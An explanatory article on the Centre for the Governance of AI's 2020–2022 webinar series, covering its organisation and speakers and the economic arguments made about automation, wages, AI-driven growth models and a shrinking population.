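# The Centre for the Governance of AI webinar series, 2020–2022

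## What was the series, and who took part?

Between May 2020 and October 2022, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) held twelve online sessions on the economics and politics of artificial intelligence. GovAI is a research group that began at the University of Oxford and later became an independent non-profit. Most of its speakers were academics, including the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor and the Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz. A few came from outside academia, including Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and Sam Altman, who runs the AI company OpenAI. Seven sessions dealt with work, growth, tax and inequality, and five with democracy, online speech, censorship and war. Recordings and transcripts are available through GovAI's events page, *AI Governance Seminars*.

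### GovAI in 2020

Allan Dafoe, a scholar of international politics, founded GovAI in 2018 inside the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford institute that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had set up in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's future. By GovAI's account, it succeeded two earlier groups, one at Yale from 2016 and one at Oxford from 2017. It was still small when the webinars began. In its annual report for 2020, GovAI counted nine core researchers and 21 affiliates and collaborators, with money from the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and the European Research Council. GovAI mainly did research, and its output that year included two major reports and 15 academic publications, on subjects such as China's AI industry and a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise in advance to share any extremely large profits.

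GovAI's *Daron Acemoğlu, Diane Coyle, and Joseph Stiglitz on COVID-19* records the first webinar, which Dafoe opened by explaining the group's name. He said "governance" describes how people make decisions about developing and deploying AI, but also expresses an aspiration that those decisions should come from institutions that are "effective, equitable and legitimate". By AI he meant mainly machine learning, but also the computing power, sensors, robotics and digital infrastructure around it. These broad definitions help explain why the series covered Facebook's content rules and Taiwan's online consultations as well as models of economic growth.

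A few economic terms recur throughout the series. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, spreads through the whole economy and changes how most work is done. Dafoe noted that economists increasingly put AI in this class. Transformative AI would go further and change the economy as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, for example by doing nearly all human work. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. Labour-replacing technology does a worker's tasks, while labour-augmenting technology makes the worker more productive. Much of the series is about which of these AI will mostly be.

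Dafoe was open about his interest in the more radical possibilities. He called them speculative, but he wanted the series to discuss mass displacement of workers, extreme inequality, rapidly accelerating growth and human oversight of highly intelligent machines.

### Going online

Before the webinars, GovAI had run public talks in person, mostly about security. In May 2019 Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the US Navy, spoke in Oxford on the dangers of pursuing technological superiority. *Markus Anderljung*, a page in OxTalks, the university's events calendar, also lists talks by the political scientist Michael Horowitz on autonomous weapons (5 June) and by the security expert Bruce Schneier (17 June). GovAI's report for 2019 also lists a talk by two DeepMind researchers on fairness in machine learning.

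The turn to economics came with Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia who had visited GovAI in 2019. Dafoe introduced the 2020 series as a partnership with him. He said he had first noticed Korinek through a paper on how AI affects income distribution and unemployment. Korinek had written it with Stiglitz, who sat on the first panel.

The series was held online because of the pandemic, which was also its first subject. Korinek told viewers that he would have enjoyed meeting in person, but that streaming obviously let anyone attend. As economists know well, though, when reaching one more person costs nothing, the most famous performers take more of the audience. He introduced his panel as "three superstars". He compared economists to doctors, who learn most about the body when it is sick. Covid-19 had destroyed hundreds of millions of jobs, temporarily and as a result of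 policy, and governments had responded with unprecedented support. Korinek wanted to know what economists could learn from this about a future fall in the demand for labour caused by automation.

GovAI also advertised the series on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and recommended it to people considering careers in AI governance or economics. GovAI said it would often draw on researchers from outside the movement, and it largely did so.

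Korinek moderated or spoke at at least six of the seven economics sessions. He was a research affiliate when he hosted the January 2021 session, GovAI's *David Autor, Katya Klinova, Ioana Marinescu on the Work of the Future*, and GovAI's economics lead by the time he interviewed Altman in GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022). Dafoe welcomed viewers to the first webinar and was a discussant at three of the five held in 2020. Joslyn Barnhart, a visiting senior researcher who studies international conflict, opened the May 2021 session, GovAI's *Joseph Stiglitz & Anton Korinek on AI and Inequality*, where Korinek was one of the two speakers.

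Sessions usually lasted about 75 minutes and included a talk, a response from one or more discussants, and questions from the audience. At the first session, each panellist instead had roughly eight minutes, and viewers typed in questions and voted for the ones they wanted answered. The Altman session was closer to a double interview. Korinek questioned Altman about technology, then asked William Gale, a tax specialist at the Brookings Institution think tank in Washington, about policy.

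Korinek said in GovAI's *Ben Jones & Chad Jones on Economic Growth in the Long Run* that GovAI had organised the October 2020 session on growth with the University of Virginia's Human and Machine Intelligence group, and that the university's Darden School of Business was the sponsor. The booking link in OxTalks (2020) led to Darden's Zoom account. The OxTalks notice restricts the audience to members of Oxford University, but this was probably an error in the form, because Korinek greeted people "from all corners of the earth".

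### The twelve sessions

The dates on GovAI's events page are not a reliable guide to when the sessions took place. The page lists the growth session under 14 October 2020, but Oxford's calendar put it on 7 October. It lists a webinar by Margaret Roberts, a political scientist who studies Chinese censorship, under 30 November, but OxTalks' *Censorship's Implications for Artificial Intelligence* (2020) announced it for 28 October. Those two listed dates look like the dates on which GovAI posted the material, but that cannot explain why other listed dates are too early. GovAI invited people to the first session on 20 May 2020 but lists it under 13 May, and it lists a discussion that it describes as an April 2022 event under 9 February. Altman's session is also listed under that February date, so its date may also be wrong.

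| Date on GovAI's events page | Date from an announcement or description | Speakers and discussants | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2020 | 20 May 2020 | Daron Acemoglu, Diane Coyle, Joseph Stiglitz | Covid-19 and the economics of AI |
| 17 June 2020 | – | Carles Boix, Tim Besley | Technological change and democratic capitalism |
| 16 September 2020 | – | Noah Feldman, Sophie-Charlotte Fischer, Gillian Hadfield | The design of Facebook's Oversight Board |
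| 14 October 2020 | 7 October 2020 | Ben Jones, Chad Jones, Rachael Ngai, Philip Trammell | Economic growth in the long run |
| 30 November 2020 | 28 October 2020 | Margaret Roberts, Jeffrey Ding | Censorship and the data that AI learns from |
| 19 January 2021 | – | David Autor, Katya Klinova, Ioana Marinescu | The future of work |
| 9 March 2021 | – | Audrey Tang, Hélène Landemore | Taiwan's digital democracy |
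| 12 May 2021 | – | Joseph Stiglitz, Anton Korinek | AI and inequality |
| 13 July 2021 | – | Stephanie Bell, Katya Klinova | Redesigning AI for shared prosperity |
| 9 February 2022 | First seminar of 2022 | Sam Altman, William Gale | Taxation and advanced AI |
| 9 February 2022 | April 2022 | Paul Scharre, Helen Toner | AI and the nature of warfare |
| 19 October 2022 | October 2022 | Anton Korinek, Megan Juelfs | Preparing for a future with little or no work |

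Where the second column has a dash, the date rests on the events page alone and could be off by days or weeks.

The transcripts need similar care. The one for the growth session has errors, some of them in the mathematics. When Ben Jones explains an equation that contains no labour, the transcript has the letter for labour where he must have meant capital. Elsewhere a sentence breaks off where a formula or symbol should be. The Altman transcript reads much more smoothly because an editor has added words in square brackets, but sometimes those words determine what a sentence means. For example, Altman seems to call "this intelligence curve" equally powerful, but the phrase is the editor's. The recordings are a better source for a speaker's exact words.

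### What GovAI planned and what it held

In its launch announcement, GovAI said the series might cover export controls on chip-making equipment, China's AI policy, forecasts of AI timelines, self-governance by the AI industry, AI's effects on democracy, and surveillance. Dafoe was firmer in his opening remarks, saying that the coming months would bring conversations on US-China cooperation, on democracy, and on forecasting methods and trends in AI.

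Two sessions covered democracy, the first with Boix and Besley and the second with Tang and Landemore. Roberts's webinar touched on China and information control, but it dealt with censorship rather than AI policy or surveillance. The session on Facebook's Oversight Board counts as one on industry self-governance if that includes a social media company's rules for content. None of the twelve sessions was devoted to chip export controls, AI timelines, forecasting or US-China cooperation.

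One session on China was listed but probably never took place. The series page on OxTalks includes "China Won't Win the Race for AI Dominance", with the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne in discussion with Helen Toner. The event shares its title with an article published in *Foreign Affairs* on 19 June (Frey, 2020). GovAI left it off both its events page and the list of 2020 webinars in its annual report. It may have taken place without being recorded, but an organisation would be expected to include all its events in an annual report.

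The other missing session is Holden Karnofsky's, which does not appear on the events page. At the Altman event, Korinek announced a future seminar with Karnofsky on the possibility that this is the most important century in history, and GovAI's report for 2021 listed it for spring 2022. Scharre's talk, which Korinek announced at the same time, went ahead.

The loss from these gaps is clearer in late 2026 than it was at the time, because timelines and chips have become central to arguments about AI policy. A recorded debate on either from 2020 would be worth having. GovAI came closest to covering forecasting in March 2023, after the twelve sessions had ended, when Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy presented a draft paper on how fast AI might take off.

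### Leaving Oxford

GovAI left Oxford University in 2021 and became a non-profit. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had offered Dafoe a senior post, and Oxford told GovAI that he could not hold both positions. The centre's standing in the university depended on his appointment there. EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* dates its independence to June 2021, and a formal relaunch came later. Ben Garfinkel became acting director and Dafoe became president. A reader of the first announcement objected that a DeepMind employee would now help lead a group that studies the regulation of companies like DeepMind. GovAI answered that people with a clear conflict of interest would recuse themselves.

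When GovAI relaunched, it kept the public seminars as one of its core activities but warned that it might change or stop any activity if it was not convinced of the impact. The number of seminars fell from five in 2020 to four in 2021 and three in 2022. Four more events followed in 2023, including one where Acemoglu returned to discuss his book *Power and Progress* with Korinek, and two in 2024, with Scharre and Ding. The Future of Humanity Institute, the original host, closed on 16 April 2024. It said that Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had imposed a freeze on its fundraising and hiring starting in 2020.

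### How far the series reached

There is little data on the size of the webinars' audience. GovAI gave no attendance or viewing figures for them in its 2020 and 2021 reports, although the 2020 report lists more than 14,000 views for a blog guide to writing impact statements. During the first webinar, Dafoe remarked that he could see Portugal, Shanghai and Brazil in the chat. The launch post on the Effective Altruism Forum drew no comments.

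The clearest trace of the series outside GovAI is an article by the Darden School of Business, made up largely of excerpts from the first session. It brought the panel's views to business readers who would probably never have watched the recording. But Darden employs Korinek, an organiser, and was publicising his event.

Citations are not much help in measuring the webinars' influence, because nearly every speaker presented work that already existed or was about to appear. For example, the summary of Roberts's webinar in GovAI's *Margaret Roberts & Jeffrey Ding on Censorship's Implications for Artificial Intelligence* repeats, almost word for word, the abstract of *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021), which Roberts and Eddie Yang released three months after the session. A scholar who uses the finding will cite the paper, and would have done so without the webinar.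 The same is true of Altman's essay on taxing wealth, which he published the year before he discussed it with Gale.

Participants with ties to GovAI mostly had them before their sessions. Toner was an affiliate by 2020 and sat on the advisory board before her 2022 session. Ding and Fischer were already part of the group when they served as discussants. The webinars are more likely to have brought in Hadfield, who wrote an article on cooperative AI with Dafoe and others in 2021, after her session, but she had also taken part in Schneier's event in 2019. Klinova and Korinek published a paper on AI and shared prosperity four months after they appeared together in January 2021, too soon for the webinar to deserve much credit.

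Korinek is the only person whose role at GovAI clearly grew while the series ran. According to GovAI, he testified on AI and the labour market at the US Senate's AI Insight Forum in 2023, and that year GovAI also hired Sam Manning, its first staff researcher on the effects of automating work. Both events fit the interests discussed in the webinars, but both could have happened without them. Korinek had been publishing on the subject since before the first session, and by 2023 governments were asking many people for advice on AI.

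## Would AI replace workers, and could it be steered to help them?

Four of the seven economics sessions dealt mainly with jobs. Most speakers wanted governments and companies to push AI towards helping workers rather than replacing them. Korinek kept returning to a harder case, in which machines can do everything a person can at lower cost. The two positions are more compatible than they look, but they lead to different advice about what to build now.

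### Acemoglu on automation and new tasks

In GovAI's *COVID-19 and the Economics of AI*, the transcript of the May 2020 panel, Acemoglu began with the fall in the US labour share. He said that, after adjusting for changes in the mix of industries, it had fallen by almost 10 percentage points in about 15 years, starting around 2000. He mostly blamed automation by the forerunners of AI, such as computer-controlled machine tools, specialised software and robots. He said monopoly and employers' power over wages had played a smaller part.

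The explanation comes from his work with the economist Pascual Restrepo. They treat production as a list of tasks, each done by people or machines. Automation moves a task from people to machines. That displaces workers, but it also makes production cheaper, so firms sell more and need more people for the remaining tasks. Demand for labour rises or falls depending on which effect is larger. New tasks help workers by raising output and by giving them work that did not exist before. An economy can therefore automate a great deal without harming workers if new tasks appear fast enough.

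Acemoglu said this happened in the four decades after the Second World War. Since 1987, he said, automation has displaced labour 30–40% faster than before, and new tasks have appeared 30–40% more slowly.

Acemoglu's published estimates with Restrepo support the direction of his claim but not quite the numbers. Displacement reduced labour demand by 0.48% a year between 1947 and 1987 and by 0.70% a year between 1987 and 2017, an increase of about 45%. New tasks added 0.47% a year in the first period and 0.35% in the second, a fall of about a quarter. A bigger problem is that these changes explain only a minor part of the slowdown in pay. Total private-sector pay per head of population grew by 2.5% a year in the first period and 1.33% in the second, and slower productivity growth accounts for nearly three quarters of the difference. Acemoglu could reply that poor automation is one reason productivity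 has grown slowly, but the estimates do not show that. They also do not measure automation directly. When an industry's labour share falls by more than wages and the cost of capital can explain, Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the rest to automation, although growing monopoly power could produce the same pattern.

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, mediocre machines threaten workers more than excellent ones do. Both displace the same number of people, but a machine that halves the cost of a product also creates a lot of new demand, some of it for labour, while one that is barely cheaper than the worker creates almost none. They call the mediocre machines "so-so technologies", and automated customer service is an example.

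Taxes can make such machines profitable when they should not be. Suppose a firm pays $20 an hour for a worker, of which $4 is tax, and a machine does the same job for $19. The firm saves $1 by automating, but the tax only moved money to the government, so the job now costs the economy $19 instead of $16. Acemoglu said that US taxes on labour have stayed roughly constant while taxes on software and equipment have fallen nearly to zero. He called this one of the top three causes of excessive automation, and chose to discuss it partly because it is easy to explain.

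This put Acemoglu slightly at odds with the other panellists when a viewer asked how to share the abundance that automation would bring. He was not sure there would be any. He also doubted that redistribution could be the main way to share it, and compared a society living on universal basic income (UBI) to one living on bread and circuses. He preferred "predistribution", which means getting the market to pay more equal wages in the first place. Coyle and Stiglitz agreed with him on predistribution.

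### The pandemic and the price of labour

Stiglitz argued that Covid-19 had made labour more expensive relative to machines, even where wages had not changed. Unlike workers, robots do not catch the virus or need to keep two metres apart. Low interest rates also favoured automation by making machines cheap to finance. He did not expect companies to create many jobs by bringing production home, since robots would do the work.

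He proposed using taxes and other measures to steer innovation towards what he called "intelligence-assisting" technology. Governments were lending to companies on an enormous scale and could attach conditions to the loans. Workers could sit on company boards, where they might choose different machines from those chosen by managers who see labour as an irritant.

The evidence that the pandemic was speeding up automation was thin. Acemoglu admitted that there were no hard data and relied on surveys of firms. Stiglitz mentioned a newspaper article about delivery robots in a British city. Korinek made the same claim about the pandemic to the Darden School of Business. The mechanism is plausible, but most of the effect should have faded as social distancing ended, leaving only the machines firms had already bought. Acemoglu seems to have since dropped the argument. *Building pro-worker artificial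 intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) attributes firms' preference for automation to incentives, established business models and the AI industry's ideology, not to the pandemic.

### Coyle on models, companies and data

Coyle, an economist at Cambridge, said less about jobs than about who controls AI and what it is fit for. She began with its use in public policy. A machine learning system maximises a precisely specified objective, much like the rational agent in economics textbooks, but politics often depends on leaving the objective vague so that people who want different things can agree on an action. A system that needs an exact target can upset such compromises, and it can also game the target. Models trained on past data break down when a shock changes how people behave, as the pandemic had just shown. She was more hopeful about narrow uses such as biomedical research.

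She also said the largest technology companies would come out of the crisis stronger. She had sat on a British review of digital competition, led by the American economist Jason Furman, and the government had just accepted its proposal for a special regulator for digital markets. The review also recommended requiring companies to share some data and let rival services work together, because exclusive data keep competitors out.

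That led to Coyle's third point, that almost no data are personal. A person may want to keep information private, but its value usually comes from combining it with information about others. One person's infection status and location matter a great deal to everyone nearby. She thought that in a pandemic this value to others outweighed the case for not sharing data at all, especially when governments had already confined people to their homes. She objected to relying on the goodwill of Google and Apple for data sharing.

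Acemoglu said that he had partially changed his mind about data privacy. Before the pandemic he had been close to one extreme, seeing government and corporate control of data as a threat to democracy. Now he wanted to use all available data against the virus, with a plan to strengthen privacy as soon as the crisis was over. He was frustrated with computer scientists who had paid little attention to privacy a year earlier and now opposed data sharing. But he recognised that his position depends on believing that governments and companies will give up such powers afterwards. Anyone who thinks they never do should reach the opposite conclusion.

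### Autor and the horses

In GovAI's webinar *The Work of the Future*, Autor presented the final report of an MIT task force on technology and jobs. He spoke while Joe Biden was taking the oath of office, which dates the session to 20 January 2021, a day later than GovAI lists it. Korinek introduced him by asking what would happen if AI surpassed people at nearly everything within a few decades, so that employing a human might make as little sense as using a horse for transport.

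In his prepared answer, Autor pointed out that people have predicted the end of work for two centuries, and it has not come. Automation, he said, makes societies richer, and richer people buy more. It also gives workers better tools, such as the roofer's nail gun, and creates new occupations. Autor said that more than two thirds of American jobs in 2018 were in occupations that did not exist in 1940; the later estimate of the share is 63.5%. Some of these occupations, like wind turbine technician, come from new technology, and others, like sommelier, come from people having more money to spend.

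He conceded that no law keeps the creation and destruction of work in balance. His own data also show a worrying shift in new work from the middle of the pay scale towards the two ends. In the 1940s much of it was in construction, transport and offices. Since 2000 it has been mostly in highly paid specialisms and low-paid personal services.

So Autor worried about pay rather than the number of jobs. American productivity had grown for four decades while the typical worker gained almost nothing. He thought weak unions and a low minimum wage explained much of this, because other rich countries had the same technology and did better. In 2015 low-educated workers in the United States earned $10.33 an hour, adjusted for purchasing power, and those in Canada earned about a third more. Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, explained why higher minimum wages don't necessarily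 destroy jobs. Where employers face little competition for staff, they pay workers less than they produce, so they have room to raise wages and attract more people.

This comparison is good evidence that technology alone does not determine wages. It is much weaker evidence about Korinek's horse analogy, because every country compared still needed its workers.

Autor said he saw no sign yet that workers were becoming obsolete. If that happened, he said, society would be very rich but would have no obvious way to decide who gets what, since most income now depends on labour being scarce. "I like the problem of scarce labour," he said. Katya Klinova ran research on AI and labour at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups. She was worried about the politics, because people whose work nobody needed would depend on the owners of the machines agreeing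 to share, generation after generation. Autor compared this to countries that live on oil or diamonds and tend to have terrible governments.

Marinescu thought universal basic income was worth considering in case AI did replace some workers. Autor disliked the idea, saying that it solved a problem America did not have and that voters do not like paying people who do not work. He also thought economists were wrong to treat work as merely a means to consumption, since it gives people identity, structure and relationships. Marinescu replied that a payment to everyone might cause less resentment, and that it would free people for caring, volunteering and art. She also wanted better jobs.

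### Who can tell which inventions replace workers?

Steering innovation requires a way to tell good inventions from bad ones. Klinova and her colleague Stephanie Bell tried to provide one in GovAI's webinar *Stephanie Bell and Katya Klinova on Redesigning AI for Shared Prosperity*. The events page lists it under 13 July 2021, but the University of Oxford's *Redesigning AI for Shared Prosperity* announced it for 21 June.

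They proposed "shared prosperity targets", public commitments by AI companies to increase the number of good jobs across the whole economy. The targets would track how many jobs there are, what they pay, how good they are and who gets them. Workers would help define a good job, since they know most about their own work.

Klinova acknowledged the difficulty. Economists call a technology labour-saving if it reduces demand for labour across the entire economy, which nobody can see from inside one firm. A new machine may cut jobs at the company that buys it, create some at its suppliers, and leave customers with more money to spend elsewhere. It may also cut jobs in another country. She showed a picture of self-order kiosks in a fast-food restaurant in South Africa, where unemployment was 29% before the pandemic. Once companies had paid to develop the kiosks for the American market, installing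 them elsewhere cost less than employing people even at very low wages. A technology's effect on workers also depends on how it is used. In January she had described a patented wristband that buzzes when a warehouse worker puts an item in the wrong bin, but that employers can also use to track how often the worker goes to the toilet.

Robert Seamans, an economist at New York University who had advised the Obama White House, argued that if people can tell only afterwards whether a technology displaced labour, a tax on labour-replacing technology will fall on the wrong technologies. He preferred to address inequality, weak unions and industrial concentration directly, and to let companies set standards for themselves.

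Bell's best reply was that governments can stop favouring machines without classifying any of them. American firms get generous tax deductions for equipment but pay payroll tax on staff, and evening that out requires no forecast. Seamans agreed. Bell also pointed out that researchers often judge AI by whether it matches a human at a task, which rewards replacement. They could instead measure what a person and a machine achieve together. Klinova noted that governments already influence the direction of technology when they choose which research to fund and which software to buy. Seamans suggested that they could buy only from firms that had adopted the Partnership's framework, and Klinova liked the idea.

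Klinova also replied with an analogy to the climate, which is too complex for anyone to trace the effect of one investment, yet companies still set targets for carbon emissions. This reply is less convincing, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, whereas the effect of software on jobs depends on who buys it and why. Klinova said that how to find a measure that was both sound and simple was the question that kept her up at night. Carbon targets had taken two decades to catch on, and she did not think there would be that much time with AI.

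### If most paid work ends

GovAI (2022) provides a recording of the October 2022 session, *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, but no transcript. The speakers had published their argument that August in a paper of the same title (Korinek and Juelfs, 2022), which sets out three worries, each worse than the last. Technology might lower wages even as output grows. Machines might become able to do any job. And they might do the work for less than it costs to keep a person alive, at which point nobody could live on a market wage.

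The third could follow quickly from the second. If the cost of a $1 billion machine halves every two years, it will fall to $1,000 in about 40 years. Wages could also collapse while some jobs still require a human. Korinek and Juelfs imagine an economy that needs one worker to switch on the machines each morning. Labour is essential in that economy, but a second worker would add almost nothing to output.

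Korinek and Juelfs took the standard objections seriously. Wages have risen with automation, but only for the past 250 years, and living standards barely moved for most people before that. Under the theory of comparative advantage, the less productive party can still gain from trade, but the theory does not guarantee that the gains will cover the cost of food. The most interesting objection is that people will always want human priests, judges and lawmakers. Korinek and Juelfs call these "nostalgic jobs" and agree that they could keep wages up if customers can tell humans from machines, still prefer the human, and have enough income to pay.

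They then asked who should work in such a world. In their model, a person's welfare is u(c − c₀) + v(1 − ℓ), where c is consumption, c₀ the minimum needed to survive and ℓ the share of time spent working. Consumption is wℓ + T: earnings at wage w plus income T from elsewhere, such as capital or benefits. There are three possible outcomes:

- If w + T is less than c₀, the person cannot survive even by working all the time.
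- If T exceeds c₀ and w is no higher than v′(1)/u′(T − c₀), the person is better off not working. This threshold is the value of the first bit of leisure given up, divided by the value of a little more consumption.
- Otherwise the person works, from need or from choice.

Automation pushes wages down. Whether that leads to leisure or starvation depends entirely on how much income people have from sources other than work, so Korinek and Juelfs emphasize who owns the machines and who receives benefits. Where income is sufficient, they would phase out work, starting with the people who produce least and enjoy their jobs least. Many welfare systems instead make those people work for their benefits.

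They also answer Autor's point about the value of work. Anyone who enjoys working could continue, even without pay. They argue that governments should encourage work only if it benefits other people, for instance by supporting political stability, or if individuals underestimate what it does for them. In the long run, they expect society to find better ways of providing these benefits. They acknowledge that this is a conjecture, and Autor would probably not accept it.

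Korinek advised the Partnership's project and sat on its steering committee, and he and Juelfs support steering for as long as wages remain an important source of income. Klinova told him that people's well-being might eventually have to be separated from employment, but she wanted good jobs until then because mass unemployment could cause enough unrest to stop technological progress. Bell added that persuading some companies to accept slightly lower profits was more realistic than persuading governments to redistribute on a vast scale.

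They disagree mostly about how long the interim will last. Klinova's measurement problem is worth solving if it lasts 40 years, but if it lasts only five, the effort should go into deciding who will own the machines. In 2022 Korinek and Juelfs cited forecasts of human-level AI ranging from 2029, by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, to the early 2060s, in a survey of researchers. Dates at the early end of that range no longer seem far-fetched.

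### Jobs so far, and the plan for 2026

Employment data do not yet show whether AI is replacing workers. In Issues in Science and Technology's *How Is AI Shaping the Future of Work?*, Autor said that nobody really knows how many jobs AI has eliminated. Hiring of young people with and without degrees has slowed in every sector, which makes AI's contribution hard to isolate. The decline in software developers began in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out, so ChatGPT did not start the decline, though it may have prolonged it. The US labour share has been falling for two decades, so AI cannot be the main cause of that trend either.

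Autor's 2021 prediction that new technologies would take decades to spread has aged badly. His main example was the self-driving truck. He now says that AI has caught on incredibly quickly, often because employees use it without telling their employer. Anyone can open the software in a browser, so its spread doesn't depend on companies replacing old equipment, as it does with trucks.

Earlier evidence from Seamans was mixed. In a survey of AI start-ups, most said their products were meant to improve decisions or add capabilities, and fewer mentioned cutting labour costs. But the start-ups were describing their own products, and Klinova had warned that anyone can call a product "augmenting". Seamans also found that greater exposure to AI went with faster growth in jobs and pay in high-income occupations, and with slower job growth in low-income ones.

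Acemoglu and Autor, writing with their MIT colleague Simon Johnson, still want to steer. They have become more demanding about what counts as success, however. Instead of contrasting replacement with augmentation, Acemoglu and colleagues distinguish five kinds of technology:

| Kind of technology | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Could rise or fall | Little change |
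| Capital-augmenting | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Could rise or fall | Little change |
| Automating | Robot that installs cables | Falls | Falls |
| Expertise-levelling | Blood oximeter | Helps newcomers, may hurt experts | Could rise or fall |
| New-task-creating | Ethernet and fibre-optic networks | Rises | Rises |

Only the last is clearly good for workers. A tool that makes electricians faster can lower the price of wiring so much that their pay falls.

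This makes Seamans's objection harder to answer. The US patent office began introducing an AI search tool in 2021, and by June 2024 almost 80% of examiners had used one of the office's AI search features. Acemoglu and colleagues still give a "tentative" yes on whether the tool is pro-worker, because it might only be saving labour. If three leading economists cannot be sure about a tool already in use, a regulator will struggle with one that does not exist yet. The economist Joshua Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, complained that after reading their paper he still did not know what "pro-worker" meant.

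In a clearer case, a delivery platform in China added a simple chatbot that turns speech into text and text into speech, so that deaf and hard-of-hearing couriers could phone customers. Their reviews had been worse than other couriers', but the chatbot closed that gap, and their overall performance became better than that of hearing couriers.

Acemoglu and colleagues concede that it is hard to target such work "in the abstract". They would start with health care and education, where the US government has leverage because it pays for 43% of health spending and 92% of spending on schools. It could set goals for AI that supports nurses and teachers, and buy tools that meet them. Their nine proposals also include the tax reform that Acemoglu argued for in 2020, stronger competition policy, a greater say for workers and protection against companies taking workers' expertise to train AI. Retreating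 to specific sectors is sensible because a health service can test whether a tool lets nurses treat more conditions without knowing how it will affect the national demand for labour.

The weaker part is their confidence that there is time. They doubt that artificial general intelligence, which they define as machines that exceed all human capabilities, is near. They also argue that AI will usually work better as a collaborator than as a replacement, because only a replacement has to be almost flawless. That was already debatable in February 2026, and it becomes harder to defend as AI agents complete longer tasks on their own.

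## How fast could AI make the economy grow, and how could the gains be shared?

How much time there is to steer AI depends partly on how fast it changes the economy. In GovAI's October 2020 session, *Ben Jones & Chad Jones on Economic Growth in the Long Run*, Ben Jones of Northwestern University explained what would have to happen for AI to cause explosive growth, and Chad Jones of Stanford explained how a shrinking population could end growth. Sessions in May 2021 and early 2022 discussed who would receive the gains.

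### How labour can keep its share

Like Acemoglu, Ben Jones treated the economy as a list of tasks. In his simplest model, each task has a fixed share of spending. If machines do 30% of the tasks, their owners receive 30% of national income, and that share rises with every task machines take over. This doesn't match the history of the twentieth century, when farmers and manufacturers automated on a huge scale but capital's share of income hardly changed.

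His solution was Baumol's cost disease. When machines took over the sugar beet harvest, beets became so cheap that people spent a smaller part of their income on them, even though they bought more. Spending moved to health care, education and government, where productivity is hard to raise. So automation raises capital's share by giving machines more tasks, but also lowers it by making the output of those tasks cheaper.

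The two forces can balance. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, the chapter by Aghion, Jones and Jones on which the talk was based, simulates an economy in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. People's share of the tasks shrinks toward zero, but they still earn about two thirds of national income because the few things they do are essential and scarce.

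This depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily cheap tasks can replace expensive ones. If it is below one, the expensive tasks limit overall growth and Baumol's effect applies. If it is one, every task keeps its share of spending, as in the simple model. Much of the later disagreement about AI and growth is about the value of this elasticity.

### Two kinds of explosion

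If machines can do everything, output is Y = AK, where K is the stock of machines and A is how productive each one is. Labour is no longer an input, and unlike workers, machines can be made from the economy's own output. If society invests a fraction s of output and A grows at rate g, output grows at rate g + sA, ignoring wear and tear. The growth rate keeps rising as A rises, but it is finite at any given date. Aghion and colleagues call this a Type I explosion.

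A Type II explosion reaches infinite output in finite time. It can happen if machines also do all the research, so that technology, A, improves according to dA/dt = K·A^φ. The exponent φ shows whether existing knowledge makes the next discovery easier or harder. To explain the result, Aghion and colleagues simplify the equation by replacing K with A, which makes the growth rate of A equal to A^φ. If φ is above zero, A becomes infinite at time 1/(φA₀^φ), where A₀ is its starting level.

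Their equation has no separate term for the initial growth rate. Adding one, so that technology grows at a rate of g·A^φ, allows realistic numbers and changes the date when technology becomes infinite to 1/(φgA₀^φ). With A₀ = 1, g = 2% and φ = 0.5, this happens after 1/(0.5 × 0.02) = 100 years. Growth speeds up slowly at first. After 50 years, technology is four times better and its growth rate has only doubled to 4%. After 90 years, it is 100 times better and growing at 20% a year.

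Nobody expects infinite output, and Ben Jones gave three reasons why growth might not come close to it. First, some tasks may resist automation, and in these models a few such tasks are enough to prevent explosive growth. Second, ideas may get harder to find, which makes φ negative. AI would then be better at finding ideas, but there would be fewer left to find. Third, some essential activities may barely improve however capable AI becomes. Power stations, for example, have made modest gains since the Second World War and face physical limits. Economic growth has not accelerated over that period, even though computers have become about 100 billion times faster.

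Part of the second obstacle may not apply to AI. Human researchers have to learn more and more before they reach the frontier of their field, and Aghion and colleagues point out that an AI able to absorb far more knowledge might escape that burden. It would still face the other part of the obstacle, which is that new ideas get harder to find once the easier ones have been discovered.

### The empty planet

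Chad Jones started from the fact that sharing an idea does not use it up, so a billion people can use the same theorem. In standard growth models, a larger population therefore produces more ideas and higher incomes for everyone. But women in rich countries were having about 1.7 children on average, below the roughly two needed to keep a population stable, and India's rate had fallen from about six to 2.5 or less.

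In one of Chad Jones's models, the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to the number of people. If knowledge initially grows at 2% a year and the population falls by 0.5% a year, the growth rate of knowledge also falls by 0.5% a year. Total future growth is then 0.02/0.005 = 4 in logarithms, so knowledge levels off at e⁴, about 55 times its starting point. With a stable population, it would pass that level after 200 years and keep growing. If ideas also get harder to find, the ceiling is lower. Living standards stagnate while humanity slowly disappears, an outcome Jones called the "empty planet".

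Governments could pay people to have more children, but they might wait too long. Parents have children because they love them and do not consider how much those children's ideas may benefit everyone else. As knowledge accumulates and the population shrinks, each new idea adds proportionally less, so the case for a subsidy weakens. Past some point, even a government that would have chosen growth earlier prefers decline. Chad Jones stressed that he was studying one force and not making a forecast. The published version, *The End of Economic Growth* (Jones 2022), likewise calls a falling world population "a distinct possibility".

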